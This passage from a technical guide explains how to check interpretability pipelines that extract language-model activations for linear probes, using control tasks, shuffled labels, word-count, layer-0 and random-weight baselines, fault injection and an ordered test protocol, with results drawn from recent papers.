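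Hewitt and Liang's results support this objection. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on the control task in ELMo's first layer but 65.2% in the second, so the score depends partly on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations. They use that difference to argue that the second layer may represent parts of speech better, even though accuracy on the real task was 0.6 points lower there. Selectivity therefore depends on both the probe and the activations, and no standard value counts as a pass.

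The term "control task" has also become looser. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses it for a plain shuffle of the labels, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it as assigning random labels to inputs. If the labels are random for each text and the test texts are new, the probe can't use what it memorised, so its control accuracy will be close to chance. Selectivity will then be roughly the probe's accuracy on the real task minus chance.

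*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of random label. Its probes predict which hidden states from a chain of reasoning recover the right answer when patched into another run. States early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can learn from position alone. The other shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes scored higher than the second control, by an average AUC difference of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen2.5-7B, so they detected more than position.

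### Confounds that survive the test

Like the comparison with random directions, shuffling can't reveal a confound that nobody has thought to control for. If every positive review mentions a rating and no negative one does, shuffling labels across all the reviews breaks their link to ratings as well as to sentiment, so a probe that detects only ratings will pass. Shuffling separately among reviews with and without ratings doesn't help, because all the labels in each group are the same. Every shuffle reproduces the original data, so p = 1 whether or not the model represents sentiment.

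If the harder questions in the medical study were also longer, a probe that detected length would predict correctness, and its score would also collapse after the labels were shuffled. The study's low scores with shuffled labels therefore don't justify its conclusion that the probe reads correctness and "not spurious structure in the hidden states".

Braun describes a real case in research on whether a text was in a model's training data. Several standard datasets take the training texts from before a certain date and the other texts from after it, so the two groups also differ in topic and style. On such data, a probe can score higher with the true labels than with any shuffled labels without detecting memorisation. On several of these datasets, a classifier with no access to the language model separates the two groups well.

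## Comparison with word counts, embeddings and untrained models

Many known-answer tests have the same weakness as Braun's datasets, because a classifier can pass them using the words alone, without the language model. Passing such a test confirms that the vectors match the labels, but not that the hooks on the transformer blocks work.

Three baselines help measure how much the blocks contribute: a classifier on word counts, the same probe at layer 0, and the same pipeline on a model with random weights. They usually get harder to beat in that order, because each keeps more of the original pipeline than the one before.

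### Word counts

The usual word-count classifier is a logistic regression on TF-IDF values, which give rare words more weight than common ones. For each word in a text, the value is

TF-IDF = (count in the text) × ln(N / n)

where N is the number of training texts and n is the number that contain the word. With 1,000 training reviews, each occurrence of a word found in 900 of them counts for 0.11, and each occurrence of a word found in ten counts for 4.6. The classifier should have the same training texts, test texts and measure of success as the probe. Including pairs of neighbouring words lets it pick up phrases such as "not good".

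In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, this baseline reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 at detecting toxic comments and jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training). A known-answer test on either concept could therefore pass without a language model. Its AUC for toxicity fell from 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled texts to 0.836 with 500, so a baseline with too little training data makes the probe look better than it is.

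Word counts can beat the activations. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) tested whether the activations of 22 models reveal how well the evidence supports a medical claim. Word counts scored 78.9, higher than the activations, and adding the activations to the word counts did not improve the score for any model. The activations beat a weaker baseline, a classifier based on length, hedging and word frequency, by 11.3 points, so a comparison with that baseline alone would not have shown that word counts do better.

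Mishra and colleagues got a more favourable result on DECOY, their set of physics problems. Their probe predicted unstable confidence in Qwen2.5-7B with an AUC of 0.760, compared with 0.651 for word counts and 0.567 for a probe on the input embeddings (layer 0). Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so word counts clearly do better than chance, but the embedding score could be chance. The probe's margin over word counts is probably slightly inflated, because its layer was the best of 28. Word counts also scored higher than the embeddings here, so layer 0 is not always the harder baseline to beat.

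A classifier based on the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions came closer to the probe, with an AUC of 0.727. The 95% interval for the probe's advantage over it ran from −0.074 to 0.141. Mishra and colleagues recommend judging a probe against the simplest baseline that could plausibly explain its accuracy. That is good advice for using the probe as a monitor, but it matters less for testing code, because the next-token predictions also depend on every block.

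Some researchers require probes to beat word counts by a minimum margin, such as the 10 percentage points in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026). Others choose texts whose words suggest the wrong answer. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 queries with deceptive surface cues to test whether probes on Llama 3.1 8B could tell which capabilities a query requires. The probes beat word counts by 12 to 23 points.

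### The same probe at layer 0

The second baseline needs no extra run if the script has saved the embeddings. The researcher trains the same probe on the layer 0 vectors, with the same pooling and split. If the vectors are taken at a full stop shared by all the texts, the AUC is 0.5, as before, but if they are averaged over tokens, it can be high.

*From Encoding to Generation* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and West, 2026) used averages over real tokens, excluding the start token, from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to classify descriptions of situations by emotion.

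| Input to the classifier | Accuracy on ten emotions |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.0% |
| Activations with shuffled labels | 10.6% |
| Layer 0 | 54.5% |
| Word counts | 54.6% |
| Layer 11 | 63.6% |

The probe at layer 11 scores 53 points higher than the shuffled-label baseline but only 9.1 points higher than the probe at layer 0, so most of its accuracy was available before the first block.

Similar results have weakened some claims about what language models know. Probes on Llama-2 can predict where a place is and when a historical figure died, and researchers had taken this as evidence of an internal model of the world. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with GloVe word vectors, which are based only on which words occur together. Averaging the vectors of the words in each name gave an R² of 0.47 for latitude and 0.50 for year of death. The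 table shows the R² for two language models.

| Target and model | Last token, layer 0 | Average over the name, layer 0 | Last token, chosen layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latitude, Pythia-2.8B | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Latitude, Llama-2-7B | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| Year of death, Pythia-2.8B | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Year of death, Llama-2-7B | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.78 |

For year of death, Pythia's gain is 0.36 over the last token's embedding but only 0.18 over the average embedding of the name's tokens, so half of the larger gain may come from combining those tokens. The average is the fairer baseline for a claim about world knowledge, but the last token's embedding is the right one for testing code that reads the last token, because attention combines the tokens and the hooks should capture the result.

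Barenholtz also tried vectors trained on Wikipedia that represent a specific place or person instead of the words in the name. They did about as well as Pythia-2.8B on coordinates and Llama-2-7B on year of death, though they had an advantage because each name had already been matched to the right entity. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding can't establish that a language model has a world model, but doesn't conclude that language models lack one.

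Averaged word vectors can distinguish emotions even in stories that don't name them. When Barenholtz used stories written without the emotion word or its synonyms, these vectors separated each of 12 emotions from the rest with an average AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. A story about grief still contains other words that are common in texts about grief. Scenes without emotion words, like Keeman's, therefore also need a layer 0 baseline if the script averages over tokens.

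### Models with random weights

The third baseline keeps the architecture, the texts and the extraction code but replaces the trained weights with random numbers. This untrained model often scores much higher than 0.5 because its computation preserves information about the tokens.

One reason is that the token's embedding remains part of the residual stream. Attention also spreads information to other tokens. With small random weights, a token attends about equally to itself and all earlier tokens, so the first attention step adds roughly

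W · (1/T) Σₜ n(hₜ)

to the vector of token T, where n(hₜ) is the normalised embedding of token t and W is a random matrix. This is an average of the embeddings multiplied by a fixed matrix. Random matrices roughly preserve the relative distances between vectors, so texts with different words still have different averages. Even the final full stop now carries a blurred word count of the whole sentence.

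Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this with sparse autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model described each feature that the autoencoder found, and they scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. They compared the trained models with several alternatives:

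- all weights redrawn, with the same mean and variance as in each trained matrix
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept
- the developers' saved weights from before training began
- the trained model with new random noise in place of the embedding each time a token occurred

The random models often scored almost as well as the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. The last alternative scored close to chance, so the features evidently depended on each token having a consistent embedding. At every depth, features from the random models responded to only one or a few tokens, such as "trainers". Features from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

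Probes can have the same problem. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after an experiment in which a standard brain-scan analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish. The paper compares BERT, an older language model, with 100 randomly initialised copies. Probes on every layer of the trained model classified the sentiment of 1,000 film review sentences much better than guessing, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable from those of the random copies.

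The paper also describes a test on Pythia 160M with random blocks and trained embeddings. Place coordinates were readable with an R² of about 0.45 at layer 0 and 0.38 after all the random blocks. The trained blocks raised the score slightly.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies by Conneau and colleagues (2018) and Hewitt and Manning (2019) in which probes accurately recovered information from randomised embeddings.

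Training makes a clear difference in other cases. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for individual entries of the activation vector that respond to a concept. Three models of 4 to 7 billion parameters scored 0.76 to 0.84 after training and 0.60 to 0.68 with random weights. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) measured a sign of memorised text in Pythia 70M. A copy with random weights showed about three fifths of the trained model's average effect, but in different layers, so comparing only the averages would have missed part of the difference.

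The comparison needs more than one random model. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which tests models of brain recordings, two random versions of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. As with random directions, getting a p-value as low as 0.05 at a single layer requires at least 19 random models. All the texts have to be run through each one, which is practical mainly when the models are small.

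If a model with random weights passes a test, that test can't detect that the trained weights failed to load, as with the unfilled attention weight in the port of OLMo-3-7B.

### Gain over layer 0

The most useful number for checking hooks is the gain over layer 0 at the chosen position:

gain(ℓ) = AUC(ℓ) − AUC(0)

Both scores must come from the same token or average, the same texts and the same type of probe. Accuracy works too.

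A researcher using the emotion test of Bollepally and colleagues might set the pass mark at 50% accuracy, five times the rate for guessing. A faulty script that saves the embeddings under every layer number would pass, because it scores 54.5% at every layer. It would fail if the researcher required a gain of at least 5 points over the embeddings, because its gain is 0 at every layer. A correct script should gain about 9 points at layer 11. With 800 held-out texts, the gain has a standard error of at most about 2.5 points if the two probes' errors are unrelated or tend to occur on the same texts.

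Reading the activation at a final full stop that all the texts share would make the test even stronger, because accuracy at layer 0 would fall to 10% and any accuracy above that would count as gain.

Taking the best of many layers also inflates the gain, as Kazei points out in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026). The paper compares each probe with the strongest of four text-only baselines. In Qwen3-1.7B, the probe beat that baseline by 7.4 points at predicting whether the model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly, but by only 2.4 points at predicting whether the answer would be correct. The 2.4-point margin was within the variation between test folds.

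A high score at layer 0 also limits the possible gain. If English and Thai are already separable there with an AUC of 0.99, the gain can't exceed 0.01, however well the hooks work. The table gives the expected score for each baseline on the tests in earlier sections. These scores follow from the reasoning above and are not measurements.

| Test | Word counts | Layer 0 | Random blocks, trained embeddings | All weights random |
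|---|---|---|---|---|
| English or Thai, average | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
| SST-2 sentiment, average | Well above 0.5 | Well above 0.5 | Well above 0.5 | Above 0.5 |
| Held-out adjectives, full stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | Above 0.5 | About 0.5 |
| Capitals with swapped answers, full stop | 0.5 | 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 |

In the third row, random blocks can carry the adjective's embedding to the full stop, and trained embeddings of positive words resemble one another. The gain there therefore confirms that the script read a block's output, but not that the blocks had learned anything. The test with capitals is harder because both classes contain the same words.

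### Why word information in a deep layer doesn't settle the matter

One objection to subtracting layer 0 is that it throws away real information. If layer 12 contains the words of a review, later blocks can use them. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to identify each token from its own activation in Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy was high in the first layers, lowest around the middle, and partly recovered later, so word identity doesn't steadily become harder to read with depth.

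The objection is correct about the model, since layer 12 may contain sentiment even if a probe there shows no gain. But a known-answer test has to check the code, and a script that saved layer 0 by mistake would produce the same score.

The study of clinical evidence shows that a small gain doesn't prove the code is faulty either. The required gain should therefore be set from a published result or a run with trusted code that used the same texts and a similar model.

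## Which faults each test can detect, and how to combine the tests

Every test in the preceding sections, including one that requires a gain taken from a published result, will sometimes reject working code and sometimes pass broken code. To combine the tests sensibly, a researcher needs a rough idea of how often each one is wrong and which faults it misses.

### Breaking the pipeline on purpose

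The most direct way to learn which faults each test can detect is to break working code deliberately and see which tests fail. Software engineers call this fault injection or mutation testing. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) gives the usual standard, which is that a test suite is effective if it detects the injected faults. The faults should be silent. *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (2025) leaves out faults that typically crash the program, because they can be found without a test.

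No published study appears to do this for activation extraction. The closest is *torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026), which evaluates a library of 18 automatic checks for neural networks under development. Gwardys injected 17 kinds of silent bug into 103 working models and compared each broken model with its working version, counting only alarms that did not also occur on the working version. A harmless change, used as a control, caused no new failures.

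The library's checks detected 78% of the bugs. A popular alternative, training the model on a single batch and checking that its error falls, detected only 24%. The gap was largest for bugs that leave a model able to learn. When Gwardys made models ignore their attention mask, the library's checks detected the bug in 93% of cases, and the four alternative methods never did.

Concept tests share the single-batch test's weakness of checking only the outcome. They pass even when the code extracts the wrong vectors, as long as those vectors still contain the concept.

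A researcher can run a small version of this experiment on an extraction pipeline:

1. Run every test on the working code and record the scores.
2. Introduce one fault and repeat the tests on the same texts, with the same train-test split.
3. Count a detection only if the working code passed and the broken code failed.
4. Include a change that should do nothing, such as a hook that returns its input unaltered.

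A researcher can imitate most faults without running the model again. Storing the activations for every token of 600 texts, padded to 40 tokens, at all 25 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B takes about 2.2 gigabytes in float32. The researcher can then use the stored file to imitate a wrong layer, a wrong token or a bad average. To imitate faults in the hooks or the batching, the researcher has to change the extraction code and run the model again.

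Chance also affects the scores, so a single comparison may mislead. *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (2026) trains the working and broken models with the same five random seeds and uses a test that requires all five differences to be in the expected direction. If the fault had no effect, that would happen one time in 32. Here, five different samples of texts could replace the five seeds.

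The injected faults also need to resemble real ones. Gwardys examined 28 reproduced problems from Stack Overflow and found only three silent bugs that the library could reach. Six other silent bugs were in places like the data pipeline, where a test of the model can't detect them. Reports about extraction code are therefore a better source for the list of faults.

*SWE-Pruner Pro* (2026) describes three such faults in extracting activations with SGLang, a program for running language models quickly. SGLang's code for returning token probabilities had safeguards that its code for returning activations lacked. In one case, a long prompt came back with activations only for its final part. A script reading index −1 would still have got the right token, but an average would have covered only the end of the text. Before the repairs, 1 of 48 test prompts gave an array of the right shape, and afterwards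 all 48 did.

### What each test should detect

Nobody has measured the entries in the next table, so they are predictions based on the reasoning and results in earlier sections. The language test compares English with Thai and pools tokens the same way as the real experiment. The sentiment and truth tests use the activation at the final full stop. The last column shows the sentiment test's gain over layer 0.

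| Fault | Numerical checks | Language | Sentiment | Truth on known facts | Gain over layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer off | Detect | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Layer 0 read throughout | Detect | Misses if it averages | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Padding token read | Detect | Misses | Usually misses | Uncertain | Usually misses |
| Unmasked average | Detect | Misses | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
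| Labels out of step with vectors | Miss | Detects | Detects if many are wrong | Fails, but for unclear reasons | Detects if many are wrong |
| Only the first batch item kept | Detect | Detects if shuffled | Detects if shuffled | Detects if shuffled | Detects if shuffled |
| Identical vectors | Detect | Detects | Detects | Detects | Detects |

No concept test detects extraction that is off by one layer, because neighbouring layers hold nearly the same information. The pass mark also has to allow for differences between models, which are usually larger than the difference between two adjacent layers. Vicidomini demonstrated this by accident when a run on Qwen2.5-3B started with a wrong default and fitted the truth direction one block away from the intended one. The result had the same pattern as before, with the feed-forward step pushing towards the true side at the chosen block and towards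 the false side at the next.

Vicidomini treats the accidental layer error as a replication, which is reasonable for a claim about the pattern. When testing code, though, a correct-looking result can't confirm the layer number, because the error moved the direction and the measurement together. If the error had moved only the measurement, the sign would have changed.

The numerical checks can detect the shift only if they run on the saved file. A researcher might verify the list of activations in a notebook and then use the wrong index when saving. The check should compare the vector stored as "layer 12" with the output of the block that label is supposed to refer to.

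If the script reads a padding token instead of the last real token, the gain over layer 0 usually won't reveal the fault. Like a full stop, a padding token gives an AUC of 0.5 at layer 0 and can give a higher one in later layers. The layer 0 AUC may differ slightly from 0.5, because the longest text in each batch has no padding and the script reads its real last token. The layer 0 vectors then take two values instead of one. This difference disappears if the tokenizer pads every text to a fixed length.

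The sentiment and truth tests can't detect an unmasked average because they don't average over tokens. If the real experiment will average over tokens, the pipeline needs a test that does too, such as the one on SST-2 reviews.

The numerical checks don't use labels, so they can't detect **labels paired with the wrong vectors**, even if every label is wrong. The language test is the most sensitive to this fault.

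**Only the first batch item kept.** If each batch contains a single class, this fault can produce the largest possible gain over layer 0, because the copied full-stop activations are identical at layer 0 but separate the classes perfectly at later layers.

The table leaves out faults that affect only some models, such as a doubled start token. Yen reports that a probe on Mistral 7B scored 0.534, close to chance, when the prompts had two start tokens. Removing the extra token changed both the score and the best layer. A concept test can therefore detect this fault in some models, but printing the selected tokens is more reliable.

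### How much a pass or a failure should count

Suppose that before any test, a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that the code is broken. Bayes' rule gives the chance after a pass:

P(broken | pass) = P(pass | broken) · P(broken) / P(pass)

The rates in the following table are illustrative. The first test is easy and misses many faults. Faulty code is less likely to pass the second by accident. The third is a truth test on a small model, which correct code often fails because the model lacks a readable truth direction.

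| Test | Working code passes | Broken code passes | Chance of broken code after a pass | Chance of broken code after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy concept test | 95% | 70% | 16% | 60% |
| Harder concept test | 90% | 10% | 3% | 69% |
| Truth test | 60% | 5% | 2% | 37% |

Out of 100 pipelines, 14 are broken but pass the easy test, and 76 work and pass. The chance that a passing pipeline is broken is therefore 14 in 90, or about 16%, only slightly below the 20% the researcher started with. Passing the harder test reduces that chance to about 3%.

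Passing the truth test is stronger evidence that the code works than passing either of the other tests, because broken code rarely passes it. But code that fails this test is still more likely to be working than broken, so it would be a mistake to stop the project whenever the test fails.

The starting estimate matters too. For a pipeline that has never run, a 50% chance of broken code may be more realistic. A pass on the easy test then leaves a 42% chance, and a pass on the harder one leaves 10%.

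Several passes count as separate evidence only if the tests miss different faults. Five independent passes on easy tests would lower the 20% chance to about 5%. But tests with different language pairs miss the same faults, so code that passes with English and Thai will probably also pass with French and Japanese, and five such passes could leave the chance near 16%. Passing a numerical check would lower it far more than passing with another language.

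More tests also mean more false alarms. If working code fails each of ten independent tests 5% of the time, it fails at least one about 40% of the time. A single failed test should stop a run only if working code almost never fails that test.

### An ordered protocol

The following order suits Qwen2.5-0.5B or a similar model. The numerical checks come first because they are quick and correct code almost always passes them. Each later test is easier to interpret if the earlier ones have passed. The thresholds are proposals based on the scores in earlier sections. The researcher should record them, with any changes, before the first run.

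1. **Numerical checks.** Run a dozen texts of very different lengths in float32 and apply the checks to the saved file. All values must be finite, different texts must give different vectors, and layer 0 must match the embedding matrix. The attention and feed-forward outputs must add up to each block's change, with a median error below 0.00001. The recomputed logits must match the model's own, and each text must give the same vector alone and in a batch, within 0.0001. Then print the selected tokens. *Any failure halts the run.*
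2. **Language.** Shuffle 200 English and 200 Thai texts and train a linear probe on half of them. The AUC on the other half must be at least 0.99. *A failure halts the run.*
3. **Sentiment.** At the final full stop of the template sentences, the AUC must be exactly 0.5 at layer 0 and at least 0.75 in some middle layer. If the real experiment averages tokens, the averaged SST-2 reviews must also reach 0.92, somewhat below the published 0.96. *A wrong value at layer 0 or a low score on SST-2 halts the run. A low score at the full stop in later layers calls for a comparison with another model.*
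4. **Truth on known facts.** Run the test with swapped capitals on at least 50 facts that the model knows. The AUC must be exactly 0.5 at layer 0 and should reach 0.75 later. *Only a wrong value at layer 0 halts the run.*
5. **Baselines.** For the sentiment and truth tests, repeat the whole procedure with 200 sets of shuffled labels, including the search for the best layer. The real score should exceed at least 95% of the shuffled scores. Record its percentile among 1,000 random directions and its gain over layer 0. *An average shuffled score above 0.55 at a fixed layer halts the run, because it suggests a leak between training and test texts.*
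6. **The new concept.** Use the same code, library versions and settings, and run the same baselines.

Halting means the program stops and saves no data. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) used several checks that halt the program in a study of AI agents that ask unnecessary questions. The scenarios came in pairs that were supposed to differ only in the items on offer. The code compared the two prompts in each pair and halted if anything else differed.

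A warning is less effective because people learn to ignore warnings that working code also produces. In Gwardys's evaluation, 23% of healthy models that were new to the library triggered at least one warning or failure.

The program should use a simple numerical comparison to decide when to halt, and leave interpretation to the researcher. One of Vicidomini's tools had layer numbers hard-coded for a single model. On three other models it marked the wrong layer as the truth peak, and for one of them it reported a coincidence that did not exist. Two other automatic verdicts had already failed to match the numbers they were based on, so the released tools print only the numbers. Because values set for one model can be wrong for another, a pipeline should also store its thresholds separately for each model.

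### What to do after a failure

The combination of passes and failures often narrows down the cause.

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical check fails | Wrong module, layer, token or number format | Find the first layer that differs from a trusted implementation |
| Numerical checks pass, language fails | Labels don't match the vectors | Save an identifier with every vector and compare it with the labels |
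| Language passes, sentiment is exactly 0.5 at every layer | The file holds layer 0 or one constant vector throughout | Repeat the numerical checks on that file |
| SST-2 passes, the full stop fails in later layers | Wrong token, or a model that keeps little sentiment there | Print the tokens, then run Pythia 2.8B |
| Only truth fails | The model has no readable truth direction | Run the same sentences on Qwen2.5-1.5B |
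| Only truth passes | A fault in the other two datasets | Check their labels and order |
| A score is far below 0.5 | Reversed labels, or pairs split between training and test | Check the split before changing any labels |

The last row describes a real case. Yen first split a dataset of paired examples at random, so one text of a pair could be in the training set and its near-copy, with the opposite label, in the test set. The accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244. Keeping each pair in the same set raised it to 0.56. Reversing the labels would have turned the 0.244 into a high but meaningless 0.756.

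For the first row, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *EKKA*, offer a way to tell a bug from rounding error. They study programs that run language models, and compare each component's output with that of a reference program:

R = ‖x − y‖ / ‖x′ − y‖

Here x is the suspect program's output in a 16-bit format, x′ is the reference program's output in the same format, and y is the reference output in full precision. A tiny constant added to the denominator prevents division by zero. If rounding moves the reference by 1% and the suspect program is off by 1.2%, R is 1.2, which is no cause for concern. If the suspect program is off by 8% instead, R is 8. The first component after which R stays high is the likely source of the bug.

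In *SWE-Pruner Pro*, the repaired activations had a median cosine similarity of 0.997 with the reference, but the lowest value was 0.33, an angle of about 70 degrees. The paper attributes such cases to 16-bit arithmetic. That may be right, but a difference this large is worth checking. Calculating R for those tokens would show how much of it rounding can explain. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, running both programs in float32 is simpler.

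### What the tests cost

The whole protocol requires little computing. It uses about 14,000 texts, most of them from SST-2. At 30 tokens per text and about a billion operations per token, a graphics processor that performs 10 trillion operations per second needs roughly 40 seconds. The pooled vectors for all layers take up about 1.3 gigabytes. Preparing the datasets takes much longer than running the model on them, but the researcher has to prepare them only once.

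The numerical checks take little compute, so they can run at the start of every extraction. The concept tests are worth repeating whenever the model, pooling method or library version changes. Dumas ships nnterp's tests with the library, so users can rerun them with one command after an upgrade.

### Tuning the code until it passes

A test loses much of its value if the researcher keeps changing the code until it passes. Suppose broken code has a 10% chance of passing the harder concept test. After a failure, the researcher tries another layer, then another pooling method, and stops at the first pass. With five independent attempts, broken code passes 41% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance that the code is broken from 20% to about 9%, instead of 3%.

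The best protection is to change the code only after finding a specific error, such as a wrong index. The researcher should record every attempt and keep a second version of each dataset, with different adjectives, countries and languages, to run once at the end.

Gwardys did something similar with the library itself. Its first version wrongly or unhelpfully failed many healthy models, and Gwardys used those same models to fix it. Gwardys then froze the code and ran it on 191 models from families it had not been tested on. The library failed 6% of them, compared with 3% of the original set. The difference could be due to chance, but only the new models could give a fair estimate. The detection rate was 78% on both sets.

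Thresholds need the same protection as code. Zavattari and colleagues wrote down their pass thresholds before each run, along with a rule for when to stop looking for explanations. They replaced one unsuitable error measure and recorded the change before looking at any result that depended on it. This is a reasonable way to handle a bad threshold. They point out that nobody outside the team saw them do this. A dated commit in a public repository would be stronger evidence.

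Researchers also tend to search for bugs only when a result disappoints them. With one of the models that Zavattari and colleagues studied, the program failed to stop at the end of the model's turn and attached the next word to its answer, so "d1" became "d1user". This made the unmodified model look worse than it was, and every attempt to improve it look better. They found the bug by checking whether the unmodified model behaved as it had when they first collected their data. That comparison belongs in every run, even when the new concept appears as expected.
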